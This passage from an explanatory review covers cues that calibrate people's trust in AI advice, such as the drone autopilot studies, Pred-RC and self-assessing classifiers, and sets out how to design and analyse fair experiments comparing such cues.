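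The main problem here was that people trusted the autopilot too little. The message appeared at a rate of 0.38 in the first stretch of good weather and only 0.10 in the storm, so it was mostly a prompt to leave the steering to the autopilot. In a questionnaire, 40% of participants said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. They seem to have judged the autopilot by what they saw it do, regardless of the indicator.

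Reading while steering may have weakened the verbal cue, so Okamura suggests that a visual or audio cue could have a greater effect because it is more intuitive or uses a different sense. This is still a guess, and such a result would reverse the order from the first drone experiment.

### Predicting reliance before it happens

Okamura and Yamada's rule reacts only after someone has made at least two poor choices. Fukuchi and Yamada's method, Predictive Reliance Calibrator (Pred-RC), is meant to act before the first one. A computer model predicts how likely the person is to give the AI the next task if a cue is shown and if it isn't. Pred-RC shows the cue only if it should bring that likelihood closer to the AI's chance of success.

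Let $p$ be the AI's chance of success on the task, and let $r_{with}$ and $r_{without}$ be the predicted chances that the person will give it to the AI. Pred-RC shows the cue when

$$|r_{without} - p| - |r_{with} - p| > \text{threshold}$$

A higher threshold means fewer cues. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation of the threshold fits the version here. In one of its examples, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, and the model predicted a 34.9% chance that the person would choose the AI without a cue and a 65.7% chance with one. The cue would shrink the gap between the AI's chance of success and its chance of being chosen from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it, and the person chose the AI.

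Fukuchi and Yamada tested the method on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs. For each of 60 images, people chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave them to an AI that was right half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence score, which could encourage or discourage reliance. The researchers trained the model on the choices of 151 people who saw the score at random, for anywhere from none to all of the images. The training data included each person's history of tasks, cues and choices. The model predicted 81.6% of choices correctly.

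Another 52 people then did the task with Pred-RC choosing when to show the score. The researchers measured success with an F-score, which is high when people give the AI most of the tasks it can do and few of those it can't. As the number of cues fell, the F-score fell with randomly timed cues but hardly changed with Pred-RC, a significant difference (p = 0.007).

This is the best evidence here that a system can leave out many cues without harm, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The people given random cues were the same 151 whose choices had trained the model, so the study did not randomly assign participants to the two methods. The F-score also rewards handing tasks to the AI, since someone who gave it every image would score 0.67 without telling good cases from bad.

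The model sometimes mispredicted whether people would choose the AI. One participant watched the AI fail three times in a row and began typing the characters unaided. For the next image, the model still predicted about a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, with or without a cue, so Pred-RC showed nothing. The AI would have been right, so the participant typed the characters needlessly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually appeared in images that were easy for the AI.

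### What the system must know about the person

Pred-RC ignores the person's own skill, which Fukuchi and Yamada call an important limitation. It aims for a reliance rate equal to $p$. If Ana's app has a 50% chance of reading a faded receipt correctly and she has a 90% chance, she should accept none of the app's totals for such receipts, but Pred-RC would try to get her to accept about half. This mattered less in the CAPTCHA task because the AI's estimated chances of success were mostly close to 0 or 100%.

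Okamura and Yamada's rule does include skill, but comparing accuracy alone leaves out the cost of doing the work. They suggest comparing expected utilities instead. For each option $x$, using the AI or working by hand,

$$EU(x) = U_s(x)\,P(x) + U_f(x)\,(1 - P(x))$$

where $P(x)$ is the chance of success, and $U_s(x)$ and $U_f(x)$ are the values of success and failure. Suppose a correct total is worth 10 points to Ana, a wrong one nothing, and reading a receipt costs her one point of effort. For a faded receipt, reading it is worth 8 points and accepting the app's total 5, so a warning makes sense. If a deadline raises the cost of reading to 5 points, reading is worth only 4 and the app should keep quiet. The difficulty is that the app would need to know how busy she is.

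A simpler approach is to learn from how people respond. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built an image classifier that displayed "I Need Assistance" when its confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%, fell by five points whenever the person ignored a request, and rose by five whenever the person stepped in without being asked.

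Eight engineers and scientists tried this rule with two classifiers, both right 80% of the time. One was trained to recognise its own errors, and the other used ordinary class probabilities as its confidence. Person and classifier together labelled 95% of images correctly when using the first, compared with 90% for the second. Over 50 images, people using the first took over needlessly 4.1 times on average rather than 9.4, and let 2.4 errors through rather than 4.8. A second round, with eight more people and a different rule for requesting help, gave similar results.

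Both classifiers adapted their requests, so the experiment shows the value of good error detection but not of adaptive timing. The threshold rule is also worrying because a person who over-trusts the classifier will ignore its requests and then get fewer of them.

### The right moment and the right sense

The cue's timing relative to the choice also matters. The drone balloon appeared after people had made a choice they couldn't undo, while Pred-RC showed its score in time to affect the current choice. If an error can't be corrected later, the cue has to come before the choice.

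The timing of a sound can affect trust even when the sound has no stated meaning. *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* describes work by Maehigashi and colleagues in which a robot's beeps, depending on their timing, affected trust about as much as spoken phrases signalling commitment or success. In one experiment with a social robot, a beep just before good performance raised trust when the robot was accurate. The same beep before poor performance made trust fall further when the robot made mistakes, and also rise more when it was accurate. The beep may simply have drawn attention to whatever the robot did next.

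Whether a cue should be seen or heard depends partly on what it interrupts. Wickens, Prinet and colleagues (2011), in *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions*, combined 29 studies of people who were interrupted by another task while controlling a simulated vehicle. People handled the interrupting task better when they heard it, but their driving generally didn't improve. Presenting the same message both visually and by sound helped alert people and show them where to look, but it slowed their responses to verbal messages.

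Results from air traffic control suggest that an interruption does more harm when it uses the same sense as the main task. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, participants were least aware of the situation when the main task and the interruption were both visual (average score 50.25). They were most aware in a condition that combined a visual task with an auditory one (average score 74.5).

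These experiments tested interruptions in general, not cues about an AI's uncertainty, and they don't show whether a tone disrupts people less than a spoken sentence. They do give some support to Okamura's suspicion about the navigation study. A pilot watching the course would probably notice a sound more easily than a line of text. But to convey both "let the autopilot steer" in good weather and "take over" in a storm, the sound would need to use words or two tones that the pilot had learned beforehand.

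## Designing a fair comparison of cues

Okamura suspects that a sound would help more than a sentence when a person is steering. This is hard to test because the two usually differ in message as well as in medium. A fair test needs more groups than most researchers have used, and often more decisions per person.

Suppose the makers of Ana's expenses app want to know whether a worded cue works better than a picture, a sound or a face. They show participants a series of totals. For each one, participants can open the photo of the receipt, which takes a few seconds, before accepting the total or typing a different one.

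### Giving every medium the same messages

A comparison can separate the effect of words from the effect of the message by testing both a bare warning and an instruction in every medium.

| Medium | Bare warning | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Caution" | "Check this one yourself" |
| Picture | Red triangle | Magnifying glass over a receipt |
| Sound | One falling tone | Two quick notes |
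| Face | Worried cartoon accountant | Worried accountant pointing at the receipt |

Adding spoken versions of the two phrases would also separate the effect of language from the effect of hearing.

A tone can convey an instruction only if people have learned what it means, so the makers should teach every group its cue and have people practise until they get it right. Carter and colleagues trained only the students who heard the meaningful voice, so the training may explain some of that voice's advantage. However, training every group hides an advantage of words, which most people understand straight away. The makers can measure this advantage by repeating the comparison with untrained people. If words work better only for untrained people, they suit an app that people open twice a year but offer little extra to someone who uses the same equipment every day.

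The next table shows invented results for pictures and words. Each number is an average $d'$ for accepting or rejecting totals, and a group with no cue scores 0.5.

| Picture, warning | Words, warning | Picture, instruction | Words, instruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | The instruction helps, in either medium |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | Words help, whatever they say |
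| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Words and the instruction each help |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | The instruction helps only in words |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No cue works, or the app flags the wrong totals |

The first and fourth columns are the same in the first four rows, so a study that compares only a bare picture with an instruction in words, as the drone study roughly did, can't distinguish between these four explanations.

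Besides the group with no cue, the makers need a group whose cue appears at random, like Carter's random voice. Comparing the two shows how much people gain just from being more careful.

Crossing the two factors takes fewer people than it seems, because each group counts toward both comparisons. With 90 people in each of the four groups, the makers can compare 180 people who got an instruction with 180 who got a bare warning. Finding out whether the instruction helps more in words than in pictures takes many more people. Detecting a difference between two gains takes twice as many people per group as detecting a single gain of the same size, and eight times as many if the difference is half as large as the gain.

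### Matching the cues and testing each step

All the groups should see the same totals with the same ones flagged, so that they differ only in the cue. For instance, the app could be right about 90 of 120 totals and flag 21 of the 30 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones. Someone who rejected every flagged total and accepted the rest would have a $d'$ of 1.37, which is a benchmark for every group.

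Making the cues equally noticeable is harder. The makers can run a pilot study under the conditions in which people will use the app, and adjust the size and volume until about 95% of people notice each cue. Making the cues last equally long wouldn't help much, because two seconds of sound and two seconds of a small picture don't attract equal attention. The makers should also present every cue before the person decides.

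Matching the cues removes differences that may matter in practice, such as the fact that a sound can reach someone who is looking away. A matched test helps explain why one cue works better than another, but it doesn't show which one to put in the app. For that, the makers need a second test with each cue at the volume or size they would use in the app.

Researchers also need to find out where each cue fails. Suppose 90% of people notice the tone, half of those understand it, and 80% of those who understand it open the receipt. Suppose only half notice the sentence, but 90% of those understand it, and 80% of those who understand it open the receipt. Either way, 36% of people check the receipt because they understood the cue. But the tone needs a better explanation, while the sentence needs a more noticeable position.

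To measure noticing, the makers can stop people at unexpected moments and ask whether a signal has just appeared. To measure understanding, they can ask people to explain the cue in their own words before any training. To measure acting, they can record who opens the receipt. The questions about noticing and understanding should go to separate participants or come at the end, because they prompt people to watch for cues. Self-reports can also be incomplete, as they were for the tones in Komatsu's treasure game.

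### Choosing the trials

People must receive both right and wrong advice, at a rate close to what they would meet in practice. That rate can give too few errors to estimate each person's $d'$. Among the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the deepfake data have about ten choices per person, and the AI was right 78% of the time, so a typical person saw about two errors. In the colonoscopy data, experts looking for lesions made 504 choices each, but only ten experts took part.

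A longer test partly makes up for a smaller group. The table below assumes that a quarter of the totals are wrong, that a typical person accepts 85% of right totals and 50% of wrong ones, and that people's true $d'$ values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column gives the approximate group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in $d'$ between two cues.

| Totals per person | Wrong totals | Standard error of one person's $d'$ | People per group |
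|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.69 | 126 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.48 | 85 |
| 120 | 30 | 0.28 | 58 |
| 240 | 60 | 0.20 | 51 |

Testing each person on 120 totals instead of 20 more than halves the number of people needed, but doubling that to 240 saves only a few more. At a real error rate of 5%, each person would need to see 600 totals to get 30 wrong ones. A reasonable compromise is to start with mostly correct totals, so that people build up the trust that a cue is supposed to correct, and then raise the error rate. The drone study did this with its six checkpoints in good weather.

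The number of trials also has to be the same in every condition. *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* reports a memory experiment on the effect of another person's gaze. The highest possible $d'$ was 3.18 when the gaze was a valid cue and 1.93 when it was not, because the conditions had different numbers of trials.

The makers must also decide whether people give their own answer before they see the app's. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed asked people to answer first. They also list "cognitive forcing" (making people think before they accept advice) among the methods that improved reliance. Asking for an answer first may therefore act as a cue itself and hide the effect of the cue being tested. Since Ana sees the app's total first, the participants should too. A separate group that reads receipts without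 the app can show how well people do alone.

### Choosing the number of people

The drone study is the obvious source for planning a larger one. Okamura and Yamada report standard errors, and multiplying each by the square root of the group's size gives the standard deviation. For team $d'$ in the storm, this ranges from 0.64 in the triangle group (0.15 × √18) to 0.75 in the verbal group (0.14 × √29). Dividing the gap between two groups by their pooled standard deviation gives the effect size, Cohen's $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level, each group needs about

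$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people, plus one to allow for estimating the standard deviation.

| Verbal cue compared with | Gap in team $d'$ | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's $d$ | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 51 |
| Cartoon drone | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 57 |
| Tone | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 89 |

Even if these gaps are exactly right, the original groups of 18 to 29 people gave only a 30 to 45% chance of detecting each one, before any correction for multiple tests. A simple correction for these three comparisons raises the required group size to between 68 and 119 people.

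These numbers are probably too low. The verbal cue ranked first, and the top cue in a small study usually owes some of its lead to chance. If the true gaps are half as large, the makers need four times as many people. The standard deviations also come from scores based on only six checkpoints, and they measure variation in the team's $d'$ rather than in how well people judge advice. A pilot with the real task would give better estimates.

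Raees and Papangelis found an average of 309 participants per study. That would be enough for four or five groups if the differences between groups are as large as in the drone study, but nine groups (four media with two messages each, and no cue) would have only about 34 people each. The comparison could leave out the sound and the face so that the groups for words and pictures are large enough.

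The choice of participants matters too. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and in 45% of them the task didn't match the participants' expertise. A crowd worker who loses nothing if the total is wrong has less reason than Ana to open the receipt.

If suitable people are scarce, each can try two cues in random order. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to plan such studies. If people's scores with the two cues correlate at 0.5, a study would need about 46 people in total to detect the gap between the verbal cue and the tone, compared with 178 if each person tried only one cue. But someone who has read "Check this one yourself" will probably take the next triangle they see to mean the same thing, so this design suits people who have already learned all the cues.

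### Showing that two cues work equally well

A non-significant difference between a simple icon and a sentence doesn't show that the icon works as well, though the system's makers may hope to find that it does. Lakens counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them that conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test starts with the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the makers choose 0.21 in $d'$, which is 0.3 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.7. For someone with a $d'$ of 1 and no bias toward either response, this means between three and four more good decisions in a hundred. The makers then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above −0.21 and one for whether it is below +0.21. If both are significant, they can treat the cues as equivalent. This is the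 same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds.

Combining this with an ordinary test gives four possible results. The cues may differ by an amount that could matter, or they may be equivalent. They may differ reliably but by too little to matter, which happens in very large studies. Or the data may be too imprecise to show either a difference or equivalence. The triangle and the cartoon drone fall into this last group, although their team $d'$ values were nearly the same (0.52 and 0.54). The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.38 to +0.34, so either could still be better than the other by almost as much as the verbal cue was better than both.

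By Lakens's formula, an equivalence test with bounds of 0.3 standard deviations either way needs 191 people per group for 80% power, if the cues are truly equal. If the makers only need to show that the icon isn't worse than the sentence by more than 0.3 standard deviations, about 138 per group would be enough, because this takes one test instead of two.

When researchers have no practical reason to choose a particular equivalence bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their sample can reliably test. With 100 people per group, this is about 0.41 standard deviations. That bound is risky here because it is nearly as large as the verbal cue's lead over the tone. Berger and colleagues chose their bound in units people care about, treating accuracy differences of up to one percentage point as negligible.

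### Keeping track of people who leave

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the same kinds of people stay in each. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that online studies often break this condition. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes an example in which one group had to justify their views on gun control in writing and the other didn't. Nobody left the second group, but 36% left the first, and most of those who left opposed gun control. The writing task therefore seemed to make people more supportive of it. Similarly, if an irritating cue made impatient people quit, the careful ones who remained could make the cue look effective.

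A comparison can be biased even when dropout rates are equal, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Reips, Overlander and Bannert (2025), in *Dropout analysis*, recommend collecting background information before the conditions start to differ, and plotting the share of people remaining at each point for every condition. The app's makers could record age, experience with similar tools and speed in the practice round.

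In *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) stress that it matters when participants drop out. Those who drop out before the treatment limit how widely the result applies, while those who drop out afterwards can distort the comparison. Of 131 articles in a journal devoted to political experiments, 60% didn't mention dropouts, and only three clearly analysed and accounted for them.

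The simplest remedy is to assign people to a cue as late as possible. If Okamura and Yamada had assigned groups when the storm began, anyone who had already got lost would not have been in a group. *The Law of Attrition* describes a similar approach, in which people who don't want to use an application drop out during a first phase and the researchers then randomly assign those who remain.

Whoever runs the comparison can calculate the best and worst cases for people who leave later. Suppose each group in the drone study began with 39 people. If everyone lost from the verbal group would have used only Auto, and everyone lost from the no-cue group only Manual, the manual rates would be 47% with the verbal cue and 44% with no cue. Under the opposite assumption, they would be 72% and 16%. The verbal group's rate is therefore higher even in the worst case, though the difference is too small to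 rule out chance. Its lead over the triangle group could be anywhere from −24 to +55 percentage points, because the triangle group may have lost more than half its members.

These extremes are unlikely, and narrower bounds are possible if the cue only makes people leave or only makes them stay. An intention-to-treat analysis instead counts everyone in the group they started in and assumes that those who left did no better than before, or did badly. *The Law of Attrition* warns that with many dropouts this makes real differences much harder to detect. It is better to prevent dropouts. According to the Pacific Standard article, Zhou and Fishbach halved them with two instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit midway.

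### Analysing and reporting the results

The makers should decide in advance which cues they will compare and then test the difference between them directly. With few totals per person, they can avoid separate $d'$ scores by fitting one model to all the decisions:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\big(-k + aW + (d' + bW)R\big)$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the total is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $W$ is 1 for people with the worded cue and 0 for people with the picture. For the picture group, the model gives $\Phi(-k)$ for wrong totals and $\Phi(d'-k)$ for right ones, the same false alarm and hit rates as before. The number $b$ is how much higher $d'$ is with words than with the picture, and $-a - b/2$ is the change in $c$. The model should let $k$ and $d'$ vary from person to person. If the makers calculate individual scores instead, they should choose the correction for perfect scores beforehand and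 remember that Hautus found sizeable errors in some conditions even with 400 trials.

$d'$ alone doesn't determine how accurate people will be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people with a $d'$ of 2.0, one of whom is right 84% of the time and the other 74%, because the second says yes too readily. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides the loss from imperfect decisions into the part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the part caused by failing to tell cases apart.

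With both scores, readers can also estimate how results would change with a better or worse AI. Berger and colleagues combined $d'$ and $c$ with the accuracy of people and AI to predict whether advice would beat another method, in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles disagreements. Their predictions were correct in 37 of 41 comparisons.

A report on the app should therefore include:

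- the share of right totals and of wrong totals that each group accepted, with and without a flag
- $d'$, $c$ and final accuracy, with the accuracy of the app alone and of people alone
- the number of right and wrong totals per person, and the correction for perfect scores
- the share of right and wrong totals that the app flagged
- the shares of people who noticed, understood and acted on each cue
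- the number of people who joined, started and finished each group, and when the others left
- the difference between each pair of cues the makers planned to compare, with its confidence interval and the smallest difference that matters
- the cues themselves, including their wording, size, volume and timing

### Signs of a misleading result

A fair comparison first needs to give participants both right and wrong advice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing only one kind a surprisingly common mistake, and the health assistant and treasure game studies each tested only one.

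If a cue lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, it is probably working like the blanket warning in Ana's app, even if accuracy rises. An unusually high $d'$ from only a few trials is also suspect.

Very unequal group sizes after exclusions are a bad sign, as is a ranking based only on which cues differed significantly from no cue.

Finally, a cue may work only while it is new. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies track how reliance changes over time. The makers can compare the first quarter of the totals with the last, but a half-hour session can't show whether Ana will still look at the sentence after a year.
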